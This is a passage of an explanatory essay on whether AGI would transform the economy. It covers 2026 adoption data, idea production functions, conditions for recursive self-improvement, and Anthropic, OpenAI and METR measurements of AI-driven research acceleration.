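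Acemoglu estimated the effects of systems like those of 2024, so his figure doesn't conflict with the labour argument. A machine that met the any-task definition could do all tasks, not just 4.6% of them. His estimate is still a useful warning that a technology may add little to output when it affects only a small part of the work.

### Evidence from 2026

The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to answers to the same Census question reported in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). At six points a year, it would take another 13 years for every firm to use AI, though new technologies rarely spread at a constant rate. These figures count a firm where one manager drafts letters with a chatbot the same as one that has handed over all its customer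 service to AI.

AI has gone furthest in programming, where the bottleneck is clear. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match.

The solicitor's arithmetic can reproduce that gap. If coding had been 36% of the work behind a release and became 2.8 times as fast, while testing, design and everything else stayed the same, releases would rise by 30%. Nobody has shown that this is the cause, and some of the extra code may have been worth less. People's limited time to try new software may also help explain the flat downloads, and AGI might not remove that limit.

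Results like these are good evidence about tools that do part of a job, and they support Jones and Tonetti's view that faster coding alone would not transform the economy. They are much weaker evidence about machines that could do the whole job, because under strict bottlenecks most of the gain comes at the end. By the 1/(1 − s) rule, automating the first half of the work doubles output, and so does going from 98% to 99% automation. An economy on its way to full automation could therefore have disappointing statistics for a long time.

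In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, economies that will eventually automate everything look the same for 75 years as economies that never will, so national growth figures can't distinguish the two in time to be useful. Davidson would look for very fast growth in a single sector that could come to dominate the economy, like the growth in manufacturing before the industrial revolution had much effect on national output. Businesses in which no step needed a person would provide a still better test. If they could buy all the computing they wanted but their output still grew slowly, that would be strong evidence against the labour argument.

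## What would follow if machines could generate scientific knowledge

Unlike a steam engine, printing press or nuclear reactor, a machine that met the science definition would invent things, possibly including a better version of itself. Many people who expect AGI to outrank every earlier technology base that view on this difference.

### The last invention

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He imagined a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can, and those would design better ones still. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, and that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever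 make".

Good added a condition, which is that the machine has to be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. The version in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* omits this condition, but the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge kept it when he quoted the passage.

Hassabis summed up DeepMind's plan in its early years as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei predicted that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. By September 2026 he sounded more worried, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to improve AI, "is starting to happen across the industry".

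People use that term almost as loosely as AGI. METR (2026) found that some apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research, others only to feedback strong enough to make progress accelerate, and others only to AI that improves itself without human help. Amodei's statement is true in the loosest sense, because programmers at AI companies use AI every day. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the strictest sense and says that AI able to build itself would be "a major development in the history of technology".

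A machine could speed up science without improving itself. For example, it might discover drugs but be unable to do AI research. Good's conclusion is about a superintelligence, a machine that surpasses everyone at everything, so it doesn't automatically apply to a machine that only makes discoveries.

### How research effort turns into discoveries

Economists often describe research with an idea production function, a formula that goes back to work by Charles Jones in 1995:

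new ideas per year = δ × R^λ × A^φ

- R is research effort, which includes researchers (human or machine) and their equipment.
- λ (lambda) shows how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the discoveries. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and the best problems already have people working on them.
- A is existing knowledge. In AI research, economists often use algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing to reach the same ability.
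- φ (phi) shows how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. It is positive if earlier work supplies useful tools, and negative if the main effect of earlier work is to use up the easy discoveries.
- δ (delta) is a constant that covers everything else about how productive the field is.

If AI gave a field 100 times its present research effort and λ were 0.5, the field would make discoveries 10 times as fast, because 100^0.5 = 10. A century of progress would then take a decade, as in Amodei's forecast for biology. If λ were 0.25, the field would make discoveries only about 3 times as fast.

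Nobody knows the value of λ for machines. Thousands of copies of one model may all have the same idea, which would make λ lower than it is for people. But copies can also share their findings immediately, as OpenAI's agents did when they worked on Navier–Stokes, which would make λ higher.

A single increase in research effort also raises the percentage growth rate only temporarily. Suppose knowledge in the field was growing by 2% a year, and the extra effort raises this to 20%. If φ is 0, the field keeps adding the same amount of knowledge each year, which is a shrinking share of the total. After 45 years the total is ten times as large, and growth is back to 2%. To keep growth at 20%, research effort would have to keep rising.

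### When better AI keeps speeding up AI research

A discovery in AI research could create more researchers, unlike a discovery in most sciences, because better algorithms can let the same chips run more machine researchers, or cleverer ones.

Suppose research effort is proportional to A^θ, where θ (theta) is the strength of this effect. New ideas per year are then proportional to A^(φ + λθ). If φ + λθ is more than 1, doubling knowledge more than doubles the rate of new ideas, so each doubling takes less time than the last. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this self-sustaining acceleration, because progress speeds up even if nobody adds people or chips.

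In these examples λ is 0.5, φ is 0.3, and the first doubling takes 12 months.

| θ | φ + λθ | Second doubling | Tenth doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.8 | 14 months | 42 months |
| 1.4 | 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.6 | 1.1 | 11 months | 6 months |

In the last row, the formula gives an infinite number of doublings within about 15 years. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "intelligence explosion" only for this kind of growth. Infinite growth can't literally happen, so some limit would have to stop it first.

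In the first row, AI does its own research and every generation designs a better one, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. Full automation of AI research is therefore not enough for an explosion, and Good was wrong to say that one would "unquestionably" follow.

The condition resembles the one for a chain reaction, which grows if each generation has more neutrons than the last (k above 1). Below the threshold, a chain reaction dies out, but research keeps growing at a declining percentage rate because discoveries don't disappear when someone uses them. Above it, a chain reaction with a constant k grows by the same percentage in each generation. Research grows at a constant percentage rate only when φ + λθ is exactly 1, and its growth rate rises over time if the sum is higher.

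The strength of the research loop may also change over time. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will be better at improving some parts of AI development than others. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. An AI that was very good at improving code would cause a burst of progress and then run out of things to improve.

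### Whether the easy discoveries run out

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), found that doubling the density of computer chips took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found similar declines in research productivity in other fields, including agriculture. Cunningham and colleagues take this as evidence that φ is well below 1, so that steady progress requires more and more research. Studies of software and AI algorithms suggest the same.

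This is a good objection to the idea that discoveries lead to more discoveries by themselves, but a weaker one to the AI loop, in which research effort grows too. Chip density doubled about 20 times over those four decades or so, while research effort doubled only a little over four times. Each doubling of effort therefore went with nearly five doublings of density. If chips could have done the research, and chips twice as dense had done twice as much of it, the loop would easily have sustained itself, because chips were improving much faster than ideas were getting harder to find.

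World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes the outcome as depending on whether self-improvement outweighs diminishing returns. Returns to research are unusually favourable in chips and may be lower in AI.

AI may also find only the easiest improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. A robot that can reach only the low branches saves the pickers a lot of time at first, but once it has cleared those branches, people still have to climb for the rest. How much a better robot helps depends on how much higher it can reach and how many apples are up there.

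### Experiments, chips and data

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If a thousand AI researchers share enough chips for ten experiments, they can choose those experiments more carefully, but they can't run more of them.

Chips already seem to be scarce. In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra for security reasons, and in the training it analysed, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing, so OpenAI's researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting.

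Better algorithms may not be able to make up for a lack of chips. Some evidence suggests that algorithms have improved faster for large training runs than for small ones, about 2.5-fold a year compared with 1.5-fold. If the best new methods help only at a larger scale, progress would slow once the supply of chips stopped growing. A shortage of data could also slow progress, since much of what looks like better algorithms may be better training data.

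The usual reply is that better AI earns money, which buys more chips. That loop is already working, and the world's AI computing power has been doubling about every seven months. But it depends on investors, power stations and local politics. In the first three months of 2026, developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects because of local opposition.

Outside computing, experiments are slower still. A cell culture grows at its own speed, and a telescope can observe a supernova only when one happens. Amodei accepts part of this objection, and thinks a century of progress in biology is plausible in ten years but is very sceptical that it could happen in one. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* goes further and argues that an AI can get good at solving problems only through slow, laborious contact with the world that produces them. If so, an AI in a data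 centre couldn't become good at everything just by improving its own code. It's less clear that the objection would stop it from becoming very good at AI research, because many of the problems in that field are already inside the data centre.

### Checking and using the results

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review is the new constraint at Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code. This is the same kind of bottleneck as the solicitor's court appearances, and AI could remove it if people trusted AI to review the code. But most research outside mathematics has no equivalent of Lean for checking results.

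Other scientists' use of Claude shows where the next bottlenecks might be. IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* (2026) reports that Anthropic studied 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026.

| Task | Share of researchers' working time | Share of Claude research sessions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Analysing data | 27.6% | 33.7% |
| Writing and communication | 16% | 32% |
| Collecting data | 28.6% | 11.5% |
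| Forming ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% |

If AI did everything except collect data, and did it instantly, research would go at most 3.5 times as fast, because data collection takes 28.6% of research time (1 ÷ 0.286). This limit isn't permanent, since better analysis might reduce the data scientists need, and robots could collect some of it. But the limit does suggest that laboratory sciences will speed up later than mathematics.

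Cunningham and colleagues build this difference into their model by separating narrow abilities, which help AI research, from broad ones, which help the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones. They think near-term acceleration is more likely in fields where computers can check the results, such as software and mathematics. AI could then improve itself very fast and solve famous problems while medicine and engineering advanced slowly. However, a narrow system might also discover a much more efficient way to learn, and the effects would spread everywhere.

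Discoveries also have to reach people who can use them. The economist Noah Smith writes on his blog Noahpinion that AGI is "certainly here" and yet the world "remains much the same". That is a fair description of 2026 but a poor test of what discoveries will eventually do, since the world also looked much the same a year after Hahn and Strassmann found barium in their uranium, which was evidence of nuclear fission.

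### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to quantify the loop. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. In their figures, a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to the index. They also assume that efficiency and research effort had both been tripling each year, so a threefold gain in efficiency takes a threefold gain in effort. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points would have to triple research effort, which is an increase of about 15% per point.

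To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. Models had improved by 16 points since early 2025, when the effect was near zero, so each point corresponded to a productivity gain of about 9% (1.09^16 ≈ 4). They conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though the loops seem to be getting stronger.

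The conclusion could easily be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high. But they also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold. Using that figure with their other assumptions lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

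### What the companies measured

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September that the company had reached its goal of an automated research intern. By this it means a system that people direct and that can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of them big enough to occupy an experienced researcher for several days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 17 September Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). The main outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, which relies on Anthropic's internal data.

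| Measure | Result | Who measured it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads", under human supervision | 26% in August, under 1% in February | Anthropic, with its own models as raters |
| Work by agents for each workday of human labour in OpenAI's research organisation | 3.1 workdays in mid-August | OpenAI |
| Successful 4-to-8-hour agent tasks in which a person intervened | more than half | OpenAI, with an AI system as judge |
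| Productivity with Anthropic's best internal model, compared with no AI | 12 times | Anthropic's staff, in informal polls |
| Pace of improvement in Anthropic's models, compared with before October 2025 | 1.9 times | METR, using Anthropic's data and index |

The companies' own figures mostly measure how much work they give to AI, not how much faster research goes. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* makes this point about the 3.1 workdays. The figure doesn't mean agents could replace three-quarters of the staff, since an agent may spend a day on something a person would have skipped. OpenAI also says high-level planning is still a tiny part of what agents do, and that people still choose the priorities and judge the results.

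Both companies gain from looking advanced, but they have also published things that don't help them. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a slowdown and mandatory safety rules the same weekend.

Staff surveys are weaker evidence than they look. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. The twelvefold figure comes from quick polls on the company's chat system. Even if it were accurate, it wouldn't show that the loop sustains itself. At 15% a point, 16 points would require research to become about nine times as productive, but a model five points better would require about nineteen times.

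### Has research speeded up?

In September Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* that the data showed no explosion. He interpreted performance on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. OpenAI reported in its post that agents generally became more successful between January and July at tasks its researchers gave them, but an AI system judged the results.

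Other evidence supported Naam's caution at the time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, an earlier advance, rather than to AI doing the research. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd judged in May that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly.

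METR's assessment in November makes that position harder to defend. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models at about twice its previous pace on well-defined tasks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

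Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* why outsiders could miss this acceleration. The scores of released models alone can be read as a single jump with Claude Mythos in an otherwise steady rate of progress. The acceleration becomes clear only when the scores of unreleased models are included, which METR saw and Naam presumably did not.

The estimate is very uncertain. METR's likely range runs from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Lorica reports that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster.

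Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show others how to go faster. That may be a good reason for the redactions, but they leave the public relying on METR's judgment. In his full statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, McCandlish also says that many of METR's conclusions match his own.

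In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed two. The difference matters because the company's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", and Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

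Even a confirmed doubling wouldn't show that the loop sustains itself. AI tools could double the pace of research once without raising it further, much as the 100-fold increase in effort produced a burst of growth that faded. A pace that kept rising while a company's staff and chips stayed constant would be evidence of a self-sustaining loop, but Anthropic and OpenAI keep adding both. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that finding because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the 11 weeks.
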